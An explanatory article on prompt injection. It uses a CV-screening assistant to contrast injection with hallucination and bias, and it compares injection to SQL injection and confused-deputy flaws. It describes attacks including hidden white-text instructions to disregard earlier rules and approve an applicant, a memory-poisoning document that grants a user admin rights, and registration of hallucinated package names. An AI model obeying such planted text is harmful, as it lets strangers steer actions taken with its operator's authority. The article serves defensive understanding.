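# Prompt injection as a security boundary problem in language models

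## What is prompt injection, and what text does a language model receive?

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, a program that reads text and writes a continuation of it. The attacker places text where the model will read it, and the model acts on that text as if it came from someone authorized to give it instructions. Security engineers treat this as the breach of a security boundary, a line that less trusted parties must not be able to cross, whatever input they choose. The attack matters more as companies use models for tasks such as answering email and browsing the web, because much of the text a model reads in those tasks comes from strangers.

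In a recruiting assistant, for example, an employer's software passes each applicant's CV to a language model, which scores it against the job requirements and can then send emails, such as interview invitations. One applicant has added an instruction to the CV, in white text on a white background, for the system to disregard its earlier instructions and approve this applicant. A recruiter who opens the file sees an ordinary CV, but software that extracts the plain text discards the colour, so the model receives the hidden instruction with the rest of the CV. The injection succeeds if the model approves the applicant because of that instruction.

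*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes a system much like this one, in which the developer tells the model to score a CV and then supplies the CV as data. That system only scores CVs, whereas this one can also send email. The risk is greater here because the applicant's line can trigger an email in the employer's name.

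### The input as one sequence

Before the model runs, the software joins the employer's rules, the recruiter's request and the CV into a single sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The software replaces each token with a number. OpenAI's *Harmony Response Format* (2025) gives the exact layout for the company's downloadable gpt-oss models. In the encoding these models use, "2 + 2 = 4." becomes eight numbers: 17, 659, 220, 17, 314, 220, 19, 13. The model's context is the whole sequence of tokens it receives at one time.

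For the recruiting assistant, the context in that layout would run in this order, from first token to last:

| Role in the tag | What the stretch of text holds | Who wrote the words |
|---|---|---|
| system | The model's identity and today's date | The model's supplier |
| developer | Rules for scoring CVs, and a list of two tools: one opens a CV, the other sends email | The employer's programmers |
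| user | A request to score the new applicants and invite those who pass | The recruiter |
| assistant | A call to the tool that opens CVs | The model |
| tool | The full text of one CV, hidden line included | The applicant |
| assistant | Nothing yet; the model writes from here | |

The first column gives the role of each stretch of text, which is its declared source. A role tag, made up of a few special tokens around the text, marks the role in the model's input. In OpenAI's layout, every message opens with a special token, number 200006, followed by a short header with the name of the role, a token that ends the header, the content, and a closing token. Other models use other markers. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, whose software library many developers use to run open models, compares two chat models that descend from the same base model but mark roles differently. For both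 models, the library turns a list of labelled messages into one run of tokens.

That flattening explains why the last row of the table is empty. A chat model continues a sequence, so the software has to add the tokens that open an assistant message before the model will reliably write an answer. Hugging Face warns that without these tokens, a model may behave oddly, for example by continuing the user's message instead of replying to it.

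Tools work the same way. To open a CV, the model writes a message addressed to the tool and ends it with a special token that makes the surrounding software stop generating. The software runs the tool, appends the result, called the tool output, to the sequence as a new message, and runs the model again on the whole sequence. A language model that can take actions this way is an agent, and it may repeat this loop many times for one request. In the recruiting assistant, the hidden line is therefore in the context when the model chooses a score, and it is still there on the next pass, when the model either sends the email or does not.

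Role tags are supposed to keep the applicant's line harmless. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes each tag as a signal of who is speaking, how to interpret the words and what to generate next. A user tag marks outside text that needs a response and may be hostile. An assistant tag marks the model's own earlier output, which it can trust and continue. A tool tag marks outside content that the model should take into account but never obey.

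OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, makes this a rule. In the October 2025 version, instructions in system, developer and user messages have authority in that order, which researchers call the instruction hierarchy. Tool output has no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction grants it some. OpenAI has since revised the document, but the August 2026 changes described in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) mostly concern other matters.

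The software tags incoming messages, and it has tagged those in the table correctly. It has labelled the CV as tool output, so the hidden line has no authority under OpenAI's rule. The injection succeeds if the model follows the line anyway.

An accurate role tag can also fail to show a text's provenance, meaning where it really came from. If the recruiter pastes the CV into the request instead of having a tool fetch it, the applicant's words become part of a user message, and the role tag alone no longer separates them from the recruiter's own. OpenAI describes the user role as covering both what end users type and, as a catch-all, any data that someone wants to give the model. Under its rules, quoted or untrusted text inside a message has no authority. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey that sorts injection techniques into a taxonomy called PIAtlas, found enough agreement among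 several vendors' documents to put uploaded files, quoted text, web pages and tool outputs together in the bottom tier. The survey adds that these tiers summarise what vendors say and are not a standard.

### Direct and indirect injection

In direct prompt injection, the attacker types to the model. A recruiter who talks the assistant into revealing scoring rules that the developer told it to keep secret harms the developer this way. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants text in content that the model later reads. The applicant with the white lettering harms the recruiter as well as the developer, without ever using the assistant or necessarily knowing which product the employer uses.

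Damianakis and Psounis put both forms into one definition. The context *C* has three parts: the system prompt *s* (the standing rules, which here include the developer's), the user's message *u*, and the data *d*, such as retrieved documents and tool outputs. The model is meant to follow instructions in *s* and *u* and to treat *d* only as material. The attacker inserts a text *x* into *u* for a direct injection, or into some part of *d* for an indirect one. The model then produces a response *R*, and a fixed yes-or-no test, JUDGE, decides whether *R* achieves the attacker's objective *O* against the rules in force. The attacker's problem is to push this quantity as high as possible:

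$$\sup_{x \in V^k} \Pr_{R \sim \mathrm{LLM}(\mathcal{T}(C,x))}\left[\mathrm{JUDGE}(R,O)=\mathrm{True}\right]$$

Here *V* is the model's vocabulary of tokens, *k* is the length of the inserted text, and 𝒯 is the act of inserting it. The formula uses a probability because a model usually picks its tokens partly at random, so the same CV may succeed on one run and fail on the next. Experiments estimate this probability as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. The "sup" means that the attacker can search for the best *x*. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about 10<sup>250</sup> possible texts of 50 tokens, so the average success rate over a fixed list of attacks can be far lower than the rate a patient attacker would reach.

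The pasted CV fits this definition awkwardly. It would count as direct injection because the text arrives in *u*, but the user is innocent and a third party wrote the text, which matches the same paper's description of an indirect attacker. It seems better to classify an attack by who wrote the text than by where it arrives, since authorship determines whose authority the attack usurps.

Indirect injections already appear on the web. Damianakis and Psounis cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found more than 12,000 of them, or about one per hundred thousand addresses. Any single page is unlikely to contain one, but an agent that reads many pages is more likely to encounter one. They also cite a Google measurement in which malicious indirect injections rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

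### Where the term came from

The name "prompt injection" spread from the blog of the programmer Simon Willison. His post of 12 September 2022, *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, described examples that Riley Goodside had posted on Twitter the day before. Goodside had asked GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading text model, to translate an English sentence into French. The sentence contained an instruction to drop the translation and print a taunt, and GPT-3 did so. It printed the taunt again after Goodside added a warning to the prompt that the text might contain tricks.

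Willison argued that this was a security exploit and not just a curiosity, because developers were already building products that added customers' text to their own prompts. The name follows SQL injection, an older attack on databases that exploits programs that mix user text with the developer's commands in the same way. Within days, people demonstrated prompt injection on a recruitment startup's Twitter bot, which used GPT-3 to answer any mention of remote work. They got it to recite its own instructions and threaten the president. Separating instructions from input did not obviously help. One GPT-3 model of the time took the two as separate parameters, and injections in the input still worked.

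Prompt injection was discovered and named about four months before the blog post. According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), the company reported the weakness privately to OpenAI on 3 May 2022, received an acknowledgement within half an hour, and made the report public on 22 September. This is Preamble's own account, but *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* (Selvi, 2022), written for the security firm NCC Group, gives the same order of events and names Preamble's Jon Cefalu as the first to report it. The user @himbodhisattva used the phrase "prompt-injection attack" in a tweet on 13 May 2022, and Willison has since credited that tweet with coining the term.

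Preamble's staff also contributed to the first academic paper on the subject, *Evaluating the Susceptibility of Pre-Trained Language Models via Handcrafted Adversarial Examples* (Branch, Cefalu and colleagues, 2022), which came out a week before Willison's post. The researchers wrote 40 classification prompts and followed each with an instruction to ignore what came before and give a different, wrong answer. In their GPT-3 example, the model gave the injected answer a probability nearly 14 percentage points higher than that of the true one. They also tested three smaller models that fill in a missing word, and reported success rates of 42.5% for BERT and 67.5% each for RoBERTa and ALBERT. Those three rates are weak evidence of injection. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the answer changed in meaning, but a model that fills in blanks may change its answer because a new word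 appears nearby, without following any instruction.

All of this early work assumed that the attacker was the person typing. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, dropped that assumption and introduced the term indirect prompt injection. They pointed out that once a model retrieves documents, anyone who can write a document it is likely to retrieve can try to steer it. They listed web pages, social media posts, emails and code in public repositories as possible routes. They tested the idea on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read whatever page the user had open in the Edge browser. Instructions on the page affected the model even when the user could not see them, as with the white lettering in the CV.

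### Injection and jailbreaking

People often use "prompt injection" to mean a jailbreak, a different attack that tries to make a model produce what its training taught it to refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon. Damianakis and Psounis count an attack as an injection only if it overrides the instructions of an application or a user, regardless of how the attacker words it.

The recruiting assistant shows why the test is useful. Safety training doesn't teach a model to refuse to approve job applicants, because approving them is ordinary. The applicant's line is harmful only because the employer and the recruiter had asked for something else. The same line would make little sense if it were sent to a bare model, one with no rules and no other request. A user who gets a bare model to explain how to make a poison has jailbroken it without overriding anyone's instructions. Prompt injection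 and jailbreaking can also happen together, as when text on a web page makes a company's chatbot abandon its task and write something it was trained to refuse.

Willison (2024) had made nearly the same distinction in a post complaining that people kept confusing prompt injection with jailbreaking. Willison counts an attack as prompt injection only if the application has joined trusted and untrusted text. Ye and colleagues are slightly stricter about chat. They count a jailbreak as an injection only when the user's message impersonates a more privileged role, for example by imitating a system prompt.

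Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* points out that two widely used catalogues of threats, the OWASP Top 10 for language model applications and MITRE ATLAS, classify jailbreaking as a kind of prompt injection. The grouping has some logic, because both attacks work through crafted input. But it also means that a product advertised as protecting against "prompt injection" may have been built mainly to stop users asking for forbidden content. Such a product would do little to protect the recruiter with the doctored CV.

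The assistant can also get a score wrong without an attacker. Hallucination is when a model states something false or invented as fact, such as crediting an applicant with a degree that isn't on the CV. Bias is a systematic slant in a model's output for or against a group of people, as when the assistant gives the same CV a lower score if the name on it sounds foreign.

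## How does prompt injection differ from hallucination and bias?

Suppose Amina and Ben apply for the same job. Under the employer's rules Amina should come first, but the AI recruiting assistant ranks Ben first and emails him an invitation. It may have hallucinated a master's degree for Ben, it may be biased against names like Amina's, or it may have followed an injected instruction hidden in Ben's CV. The ranking and the email are the same in all three cases, so the recruiter can't tell from them which fault occurred.

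The recruiter can find out by checking one thing at a time. Comparing the assistant's stated reasons with Ben's CV would expose the invented degree. Swapping the two names and running the assistant again tests for bias, and deleting the hidden line tests for injection. The last two tests need many runs because the assistant's answers vary.

| | Hallucination | Bias | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
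| Who or what causes it | Gaps in what the model learned, and training that rewards guessing | Patterns in the training text, and later training that shifts them | A person who writes text for the model to act on |
| Standard broken | Truth | Equal treatment | Authority to direct the assistant |
| Usual measure | Share of answers that are wrong, next to the share the model declines to give | Difference in outcome between matched CVs | Share of attack attempts that succeed |
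| Repair | Checking facts, and rewarding the model for admitting doubt | Retraining, and auditing the results | Limiting what untrusted text can cause |

### Faults that need no attacker

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, trace hallucination to two stages of a model's development. In the first, the model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. It can learn spelling this way because spelling follows patterns, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday from patterns. They prove that this stage produces errors even if the training text contains none. In a simplified setting, if 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

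Later training reduces these errors, but most tests reward guessing because they give no more credit for "I don't know" than for a wrong answer. On SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher for accuracy than GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini got more than three-quarters of the questions wrong, while GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question. If a correct answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0.75 and an error earns nothing, a model scores best by answering only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

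Ben's invented degree is a slightly different error, because the correct information is in the context. An earlier preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), discusses a similar case, in which a model miscounted the letters in a word the user had supplied. The researchers attribute the miscount to a model poorly suited to the task rather than to missing knowledge. They also argue that hallucination is avoidable, since a system that answers from a fixed list and otherwise declines would never hallucinate.

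Bias is harder to see in a single decision, so researchers compare many. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave fourteen models pairs of fictitious applicants for real American job postings. The two profiles in each pair were identical except for the name, which was distinctively Black in one and distinctively White in the other. The model answered yes or no to a phone interview, and the researchers calculated the gap in percentage points:

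$$\Delta = \left[P(\text{yes} \mid \text{White}) - P(\text{yes} \mid \text{Black})\right] \times 100$$

OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, accepted only the White-named applicant in 953 of 24,024 pairs and only the Black-named applicant in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points. The name changed the answer in all 1,396 of those pairs, but only the imbalance between the two counts shows bias against a group. Models released since 2024 had either no significant gap or a gap of up to 3.01 points in favour of Black-named applicants. Gao and colleagues suggest that later training caused the reversal, and regard bias in either direction as unfair.

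The result also depends on which output the researchers examine. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, made twelve versions of each of 2,484 CVs, with the same work history, education and skills but different signs of gender and ethnicity. All five models they tested estimated higher salaries for the male versions, by 0.98% to 2.82% on average. The models recommended management jobs only slightly more often for men, so an audit of the job recommendations alone would have found little bias. Part of the salary gap came from descriptive words, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women, which the researchers had added along with the names.

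Bias can also be difficult to repair. Keita and colleagues cite an experiment by Karvonen and Marks in which simple instructions to avoid bias stopped working once the prompt included realistic context. Still, everyone working on these repairs is trying to improve the model's answers, and no applicant is trying to defeat the repairs.

### Who may determine the output

If Ben planted the hidden line, he is an adversary, someone who deliberately works against the people a system serves. Security engineers describe the damage an adversary can do by which of three properties it breaks. Confidentiality means information reaches only people entitled to it. Ben would break it if his line got the assistant to email him the other applicants' CVs. Integrity means only people entitled to change data or decisions can change them. *AI Security Beyond Core Domains* (2025) classifies hidden text in CVs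 as an attack on the integrity of the evaluation process. Availability means a system keeps working for the people who need it. A CV that trapped the assistant in an endless series of tool calls would break availability.

An agent also has authority to act. The assistant is allowed to send mail from the employer's account, so if it obeys Ben's line, Ben in effect gains a permission he does not otherwise have. David C therefore advises designers to judge the possible damage by asking what an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools.

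Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, express this idea as a property called source authorization. Their framework covers confidentiality and integrity and leaves availability mostly to ordinary system defences. Checking for source authorization takes two of the framework's five functions. The first, *I*, takes an action *a* and returns the inputs that functioned as instructions for it. The second, 𝓛, takes an input and returns its sources. If *S*<sub>auth</sub> is the set of authenticated sources, such as a logged-in user, an action violates source authorization when

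$$\exists x \in I(a),\ \exists s \in \mathcal{L}(x) : s \notin S_{\mathrm{auth}}$$

This means that at least one text that directed the action came from a source outside that set. If the hidden line directed the invitation, *x* is the line and *s* is Ben. Both functions are idealized, and tracing an action back to the text that caused it is still an open research problem.

The formula has no term for whether the action was good. If Ben really was the best applicant, and the assistant would have wrongly ranked him second without the hidden line, then the injection makes the ranking accurate and fair. It is still a breach, because Ben chose the winner, and a weaker applicant could use the same line. The invented degree is the reverse case, a false output without a breach. Hallucination and bias are therefore faults in the content of a model's output, while injection is a fault in who could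 determine that output.

An example from Siu and colleagues supports this view. A user asks a cooking assistant to order ingredients for dinner, and the recipe page contains an instruction to pay with a particular saved card. Paying by card serves the user's purpose, and the order arrives. Siu and colleagues still count the payment as a security violation, because only the user should decide which card to use.

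Their full definition of a secure action is more lenient, however, because it allows an instruction from an unauthenticated source if the resulting action serves the user's objective. Likewise, they count an attack as indirect prompt injection only if the source lacks authority and the action fails to serve that objective. They have a good reason for the exception, since someone who asks an assistant to follow a recipe wants it to obey the line about the oven temperature. But the exception would also allow the card payment that they had just called a violation, as well as Ben's deserved invitation.

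A narrower exception would avoid the conflict by covering only the decisions the user had delegated to the source. The cook has delegated the choice of ingredients and oven temperature to the recipe page, but not the means of payment. The recruiter has accepted each CV as evidence about its author, but has not delegated the ranking to it. The same test of delegation works for direct injection, where the recruiter is an authenticated user who may decide whom to interview but may not override the developer's rule that the scoring method is secret. However, people rarely spell out what they have delegated, so software applying this test would often have to guess.

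### Why average error rates mislead

A hallucination rate is an average over test cases. If the assistant invents a qualification for 1% of applicants, an employer with 5,000 applicants can expect about 50 such errors and decide how much checking they justify. The estimate holds as long as the incoming CVs resemble those in the test, but an adversary can deliberately send ones that don't.

Let *e*(*x*) be the chance that the assistant goes wrong on a CV *x*, and *D*(*x*) the share of ordinary CVs that are identical to *x*. The average error rate and the rate available to an attacker are then different quantities:

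$$\text{average} = \sum_x D(x)\,e(x) \qquad\qquad \text{worst case} = \max_x e(x)$$

Suppose one CV in a million contains wording that always fools the assistant, and no other CV fools it. The average error rate is one in a million, but an attacker who finds that wording succeeds every time. A bias audit like those New York City requires for automated hiring tools could miss this weakness, because its test CVs are unlikely to contain the wording.

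Computer security has long treated deliberate attacks as a separate problem from reliability. In *Programming Satan's Computer*, Anderson and Needham describe the security engineer's task as coping with a machine whose answers are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". Schneier, in *Security Engineering*, contrasts this with "Murphy's computer", where a program must survive only random errors and mistakes.

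Repeated attempts also make a low success rate less reassuring. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, all *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. The chance of at least one success is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the probability that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63%. With 300 attempts, it rises to about 95%.

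The formula assumes that every attempt has the same odds of success, but an average can combine systems with very different odds. Suppose the 1% is an average over 100 employers' systems. If each system fails 1% of the time, 100 attempts on any one of them have a 63% chance of at least one success. If one system always fails and the other 99 never do, 100 attempts on a randomly chosen system have only a 1% chance. For a given average, any variation between systems lowers the chance of success.

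Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found such variation in data on repeated jailbreak attempts. For any single harmful request, the chance that every attempt failed shrank exponentially with the number of attempts. Averaged over 159 requests, this chance shrank much more slowly for most of the models, because a few requests with very low odds of success dominated the average.

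Attempts may also affect one another. If a model always picks its most likely token, 100 copies of the same CV amount to a single attempt. An attacker who revises the text after each failure may succeed more often than the formula predicts. Failures can also help the defender. David C points out that failed tool calls may reveal an attacker who is still refining the attack.

In hiring, applicants who try prompt injection also compete with each other, because they can't all rank first. Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, added self-promotional text to CVs without adding any qualifications. The text reliably raised an applicant's rank when the applicants were similar and few of them used it.

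### Where the categories overlap

Ben might use his hidden line only to ask the assistant to mention a PhD he doesn't have when it summarizes his CV. The assistant could also have hallucinated the same sentence. When the hidden line causes it, the output is both false and the result of a breach. It falls under source authorization because Siu and colleagues count a message to the user as an action.

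The cause still matters because a fix for one fault may not work for the other. Kalai and colleagues tested a check for hallucination on four leading models. The model answers a question twice, compares the answers, and declines to answer if they disagree. All four models made fewer errors with the check, but they also gave fewer correct answers. The check works because invented details tend to vary from one answer to the next. Ben's line would push both answers towards the same PhD, so they would probably agree and pass the check. Comparing the summary with the visible CV would catch the false claim whether the model invented it or Ben's line caused it, but Ben could still control the assistant.

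An applicant can also exploit a bias. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, found that models screening CVs tend to favour those they wrote over equivalent CVs written by people. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified applicants with human-written CVs. If Ben learns which model the employer uses and has it rewrite his CV, he is deliberately choosing his input to influence the model, as an attacker does.

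But he has not injected anything. He is entitled to word his own CV, and the assistant is right to treat it as evidence but weighs it badly. The remedies are also those for bias. Xu and colleagues told the models to ignore where a CV came from, or combined their votes with those of smaller models, which reduced the preference for a model's own writing by 17% to 63%. By the same reasoning, "prompt injection" is a loose name for the self-promotional text that Baxi and colleagues tested, because it fits wording that tells the model what to conclude but not wording that merely boasts.

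A hallucination can create a security hole when a model writing code names a package that doesn't exist. Packages are bundles of reusable code that programmers download from a public registry, and an attacker can register the invented name there and upload malicious software under it. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, collected nearly 200,000 responses from five recent models and found that 3.6% to 5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist. Recurring names matter more to an attacker than the average rate, and 104 of the invented names came up in responses from all five models.

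This is already a practical risk, though attackers have registered few of the names. About 1% of the invented names were registered within six months, one of them with malware. At least 23 other names that the models suggested had hosted malware before the registries removed it. A programmer who installs such a package suffers a security breach, but it isn't prompt injection, because the attacker never put text in the model's context. Reducing hallucination would help to reduce this risk, but checking that a package exists wouldn't help once an attacker has registered it.

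The hardest cases are planted falsehoods that contain no instruction. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines 196,682 real CVs from the recruiting platform hireEZ and flags 2,030, about 1%, for hidden text. In more than 90% of the flagged CVs, the hidden text contained no command, only material such as extra skills, experience or degrees. The paper calls this data injection and counts it as a form of prompt injection, but does not measure whether it changed any hiring decisions. Some of the hidden text dates from 2019, before screening by language model was common, so those applicants were probably trying to fool keyword searches.

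*ResumeShield* (2026) defines the weakness in CV screening more narrowly, as untrusted text reaching the channel meant for instructions. Hiding the text is only a way to deliver it. On that definition, a hidden claim to know Python is an ordinary lie, much like the same claim in visible text. It damages the integrity of the ranking, but the assistant is still using the CV as evidence about its author. Tools that detect commands rarely catch such lies. When Zhang and colleagues tested two on 100 CVs known to contain hidden text, one caught 5 and the other 7. Their own detectors look for text that software can extract from a CV but a human reader can't see, so they can expose hidden lies but not visible ones.

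A false statement can still cross a security boundary if it concerns authority. In an example from Siu and colleagues, a malicious document leads an agent to store in its memory that a user named Alice has temporary administrator rights to every database. The document contains no command, but when Alice later asks for data, the agent gives her access it should have refused. This is a breach because the document had no authority to set Alice's permissions.

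The equivalent in hiring would be a CV stating that the manager has already approved Ben. Zhang and colleagues found a hidden line much like this and classified it as an instruction, although grammatically it is a statement. That seems right, because the CV is supposed to provide evidence about Ben's skills, while approving him is the manager's decision. The distinction between injection and other faults therefore still holds in these cases, but it depends on what a text was allowed to determine, not on its phrasing.

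The difference is least clear when a text merely influences the model. Siu and colleagues acknowledge that their framework treats each input as either an instruction or not, whereas influence comes in degrees. A flattering CV may shift Ben's score by one point or by ten, and the definition does not set the point at which persuading the assistant becomes controlling it.

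## What kind of vulnerability is it?

Security engineers usually compare prompt injection with one of two older flaws. In SQL injection, a database runs data as if it were a command. In a confused deputy attack, a program misuses its authority on behalf of someone who has less. These comparisons suggest different fixes, so a developer who relies on the wrong one may spend months on a defence that can't work.

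### Data run as a command

SQL is the language most programs use to query databases. Suppose the employer's website lets applicants check their status by typing a surname, and the program builds each query by pasting the surname between two quotation marks:

```
SELECT status FROM applicants WHERE surname = 'Okafor'
```

An applicant named O'Brien breaks the query without meaning to:

```
SELECT status FROM applicants WHERE surname = 'O'Brien'
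```

The database treats the apostrophe as the closing quotation mark, parses the rest of the name as SQL, and returns an error. An attacker would type valid SQL after the apostrophe, such as a condition that is true for every row. The database would then return every applicant's status.

A parameterised query prevents this by sending the command and the data separately:

```
SELECT status FROM applicants WHERE surname = ?
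```

The database first works out the structure of the command, with the question mark holding the place of one value. The program then supplies the surname, and the database compares it, apostrophe included, with the surnames on file. Because the structure is already fixed, nothing in the surname can add a condition to it, so the programmer doesn't need to know what an attack looks like.

A placeholder in a parameterised query can stand for a value but not for the name of a table or column, and programmers can forget to use one. MITRE, a non-profit that catalogues software flaws, still ranked SQL injection second in its 2025 list of the most dangerous weaknesses. But when a programmer does use a placeholder, the value can't become a command, however the attacker words it.

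If prompt injection were the same kind of flaw, developers could hope for an equally complete fix, such that the model would never treat the contents of a slot for the CV as instructions. The early GPT-3 model had a separate input parameter, but it did not provide this protection.

### A deputy with two masters

*The Confused Deputy (or why capabilities might have been invented)* (Hardy, 1988) recounts a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can execute, and name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics about how people used the programming language and wrote them to a file in its own directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to files in that directory.

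The company's billing records were in the same directory. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place to write debugging output. When the compiler tried to open the file, the operating system checked the compiler's licence and allowed access, so the compiler overwrote the billing records.

Here the compiler used the file name the user supplied as a file name, not as a command. According to Hardy, the problem was that the compiler "serves two masters and carries some authority from each". It needed its own licence to write the statistics and the user's permissions to write the debugging output, but it had no way to tell the operating system which to apply.

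Hardy considered having the compiler check for the billing file's name, but that would have left other sensitive files exposed. Refusing every file in the directory would have blocked people with a legitimate reason to write there. Tymshare instead added a command that let a program specify whose authority it was using. That would have stopped this attack, but some programs soon needed more than two authorities, and the changes spread through the system.

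Hardy preferred to fix this with capabilities. A capability both identifies a file and authorizes whoever holds it to write to that file. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name. A user without a capability for the billing file could not pass one to the compiler, so the compiler would not need to check the user's permissions.

The recruiting assistant is in a similar position to the compiler. It has permission to send mail from the employer's account, and it reads text written by applicants who don't. By this comparison, the developer should make sure that nothing in the CVs can cause the assistant to act with the employer's authority, instead of trying to clean up the CVs.

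However, separate parts of Hardy's compiler wrote the statistics and the debugging output, so once the compiler could specify which authority it was using, it could specify the right one for each request. When the assistant calls its mail tool, neither the assistant nor the surrounding software can reliably determine whether the recruiter's request or Ben's hidden line prompted the call. A capability system can restrict which calls are possible, but it can't identify which of the two prompted a call.

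### The "inherently confusable deputy"

David C argues in a December 2025 post for the NCSC that the comparison with SQL injection is dangerous because it leads developers to expect a repair like the parameterised query. A database engine carries out instructions, and it stores data or uses it in a query. A language model only predicts the next token from the text so far, and has no separate channel for instructions that a developer could close to outsiders. Developers can train the model to favour some text or mark other text as data, but this imposes a distinction that isn't built into the technology.

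David C therefore proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, such as Hardy's compiler, but David C argues that they can only reduce the risk from an inherently confusable one. An organisation that can't tolerate the remaining risk in a task may need to avoid using language models for it.

A filter that blocks known attack phrases won't help much, because an attacker can keep rephrasing. David C prefers safeguards that don't rely on a model's judgement, and recommends that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges drop to that party's level. This rule came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under it, the recruiting assistant would lose access to the mail tool as soon as it opened Ben's CV.

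This argument describes current models and also forecasts that no full repair will come. The description seems right, at least for security purposes, because a role tag may influence a model but nothing forces the model to follow it. The forecast is less certain. Today's models have no built-in distinction, but that doesn't prove that nobody could build one, and David C says only that there is "a good chance" of never having a repair as good as the one for SQL. The forecast has held so far. In June 2026, Ariel Fogel, a researcher with the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), was still calling prompt injection an "unresolved problem", according to *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026).

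The deputy comparison also doesn't cover some of the harm. If the assistant has no mail tool, Ben's line can still move him to the top of the ranking. The recruiter, who is allowed to send invitations, then sends him one. Ben has decided who gets invited without anyone exceeding their permissions. SQL injection is a better comparison for this part of the attack, because both start when text supplied as data works as an instruction.

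David C's larger worry is that prompt injection will repeat the history of SQL injection. Attackers knew about SQL injection in the 1990s, but the attacks peaked around 2010, when databases were a core part of many websites and few of those sites had protected themselves. A decade of breaches led to better defaults. Companies are now adding language models to most kinds of application, and David C expects a similar wave of breaches if they design those applications without prompt injection in mind.

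### How the catalogues classify it

Developers often choose defences by looking up a flaw in a public catalogue, so a flaw's classification affects which defences they choose. One such catalogue, MITRE's Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), lists the kinds of mistake that make software vulnerable. Its entry *CWE-1427* covers prompts built so that the model fails to distinguish users' input from the developer's directives. MITRE files this entry under command injection, in the same broad family as SQL injection. Confused deputies have a separate entry, CWE-441, and MITRE lists no relationship between the two.

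The recommended fixes follow from that choice. In one of MITRE's examples, a chatbot explains the difference between two CWE entries, and an attacker adds an instruction after an entry number. MITRE's fix rejects any input that isn't "CWE-" followed by digits. This works completely because valid input has such a narrow form. A CV can contain almost any sentence, so the recruiting assistant has no equivalent test.

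MITRE also rates the removal of "intentionally misleading or dangerous characters" as highly effective. That seems too optimistic for free text, since Ben's line could use only ordinary letters and spaces. MITRE acknowledges in the same entry that a model often can't identify malicious instructions. In another example, MITRE adds an instruction to the system prompt never to reveal a secret token and describes the risk as "significantly mitigated", but Goodside's similar warning to GPT-3 failed. MITRE also suggests keeping secrets out of the prompt, which is a much stronger measure because the model can't repeat a token it never received.

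The entry may not cover Ben's CV. MITRE notes that a different entry might be needed if the core problem is trust in a third party's text, as may happen in indirect injection. Reporters use the existing entry for a wide range of flaws. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a page in a public vulnerability database, listed 19 flaws under it in August 2026. One that GCVE published in June affected the programming tool Eclipse Theia. Versions before 1.71.0 automatically loaded certain prompt files from any project a user opened, and those files could override the AI agent's system prompt. The software gave a stranger's text the authority of the system role, which is an ordinary programming mistake that can be fixed in the usual way.

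OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used security guidance, ranks prompt injection as the most important risk in the August 2026 edition of its Top 10 for language model applications, as it did in both earlier editions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Misinformation, whose causes include hallucination and biased data, is a separate entry in seventh place. OWASP thus separates injection from faults of content, although it says an injection can produce biased output.

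Prompt injection ranks first in OWASP's top ten because of practitioners' judgement. On recorded incidents alone, it wouldn't have made the list. OWASP attributes this to teams working hard to stop injections, which leaves few clean examples in public databases. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if practitioners overestimated the danger.

How people classify incidents may also matter. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists the next two entries as sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency, which means giving a model more tools, permissions or freedom to act than its task requires. If Ben's line made the assistant email him other applicants' CVs, the incident would fit all three entries. In the announcement by the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026), Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity says that expert opinion and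 the incident record match most clearly on excessive agency. This somewhat supports the confused deputy view, since excessive agency means that the deputy is allowed to do too much.

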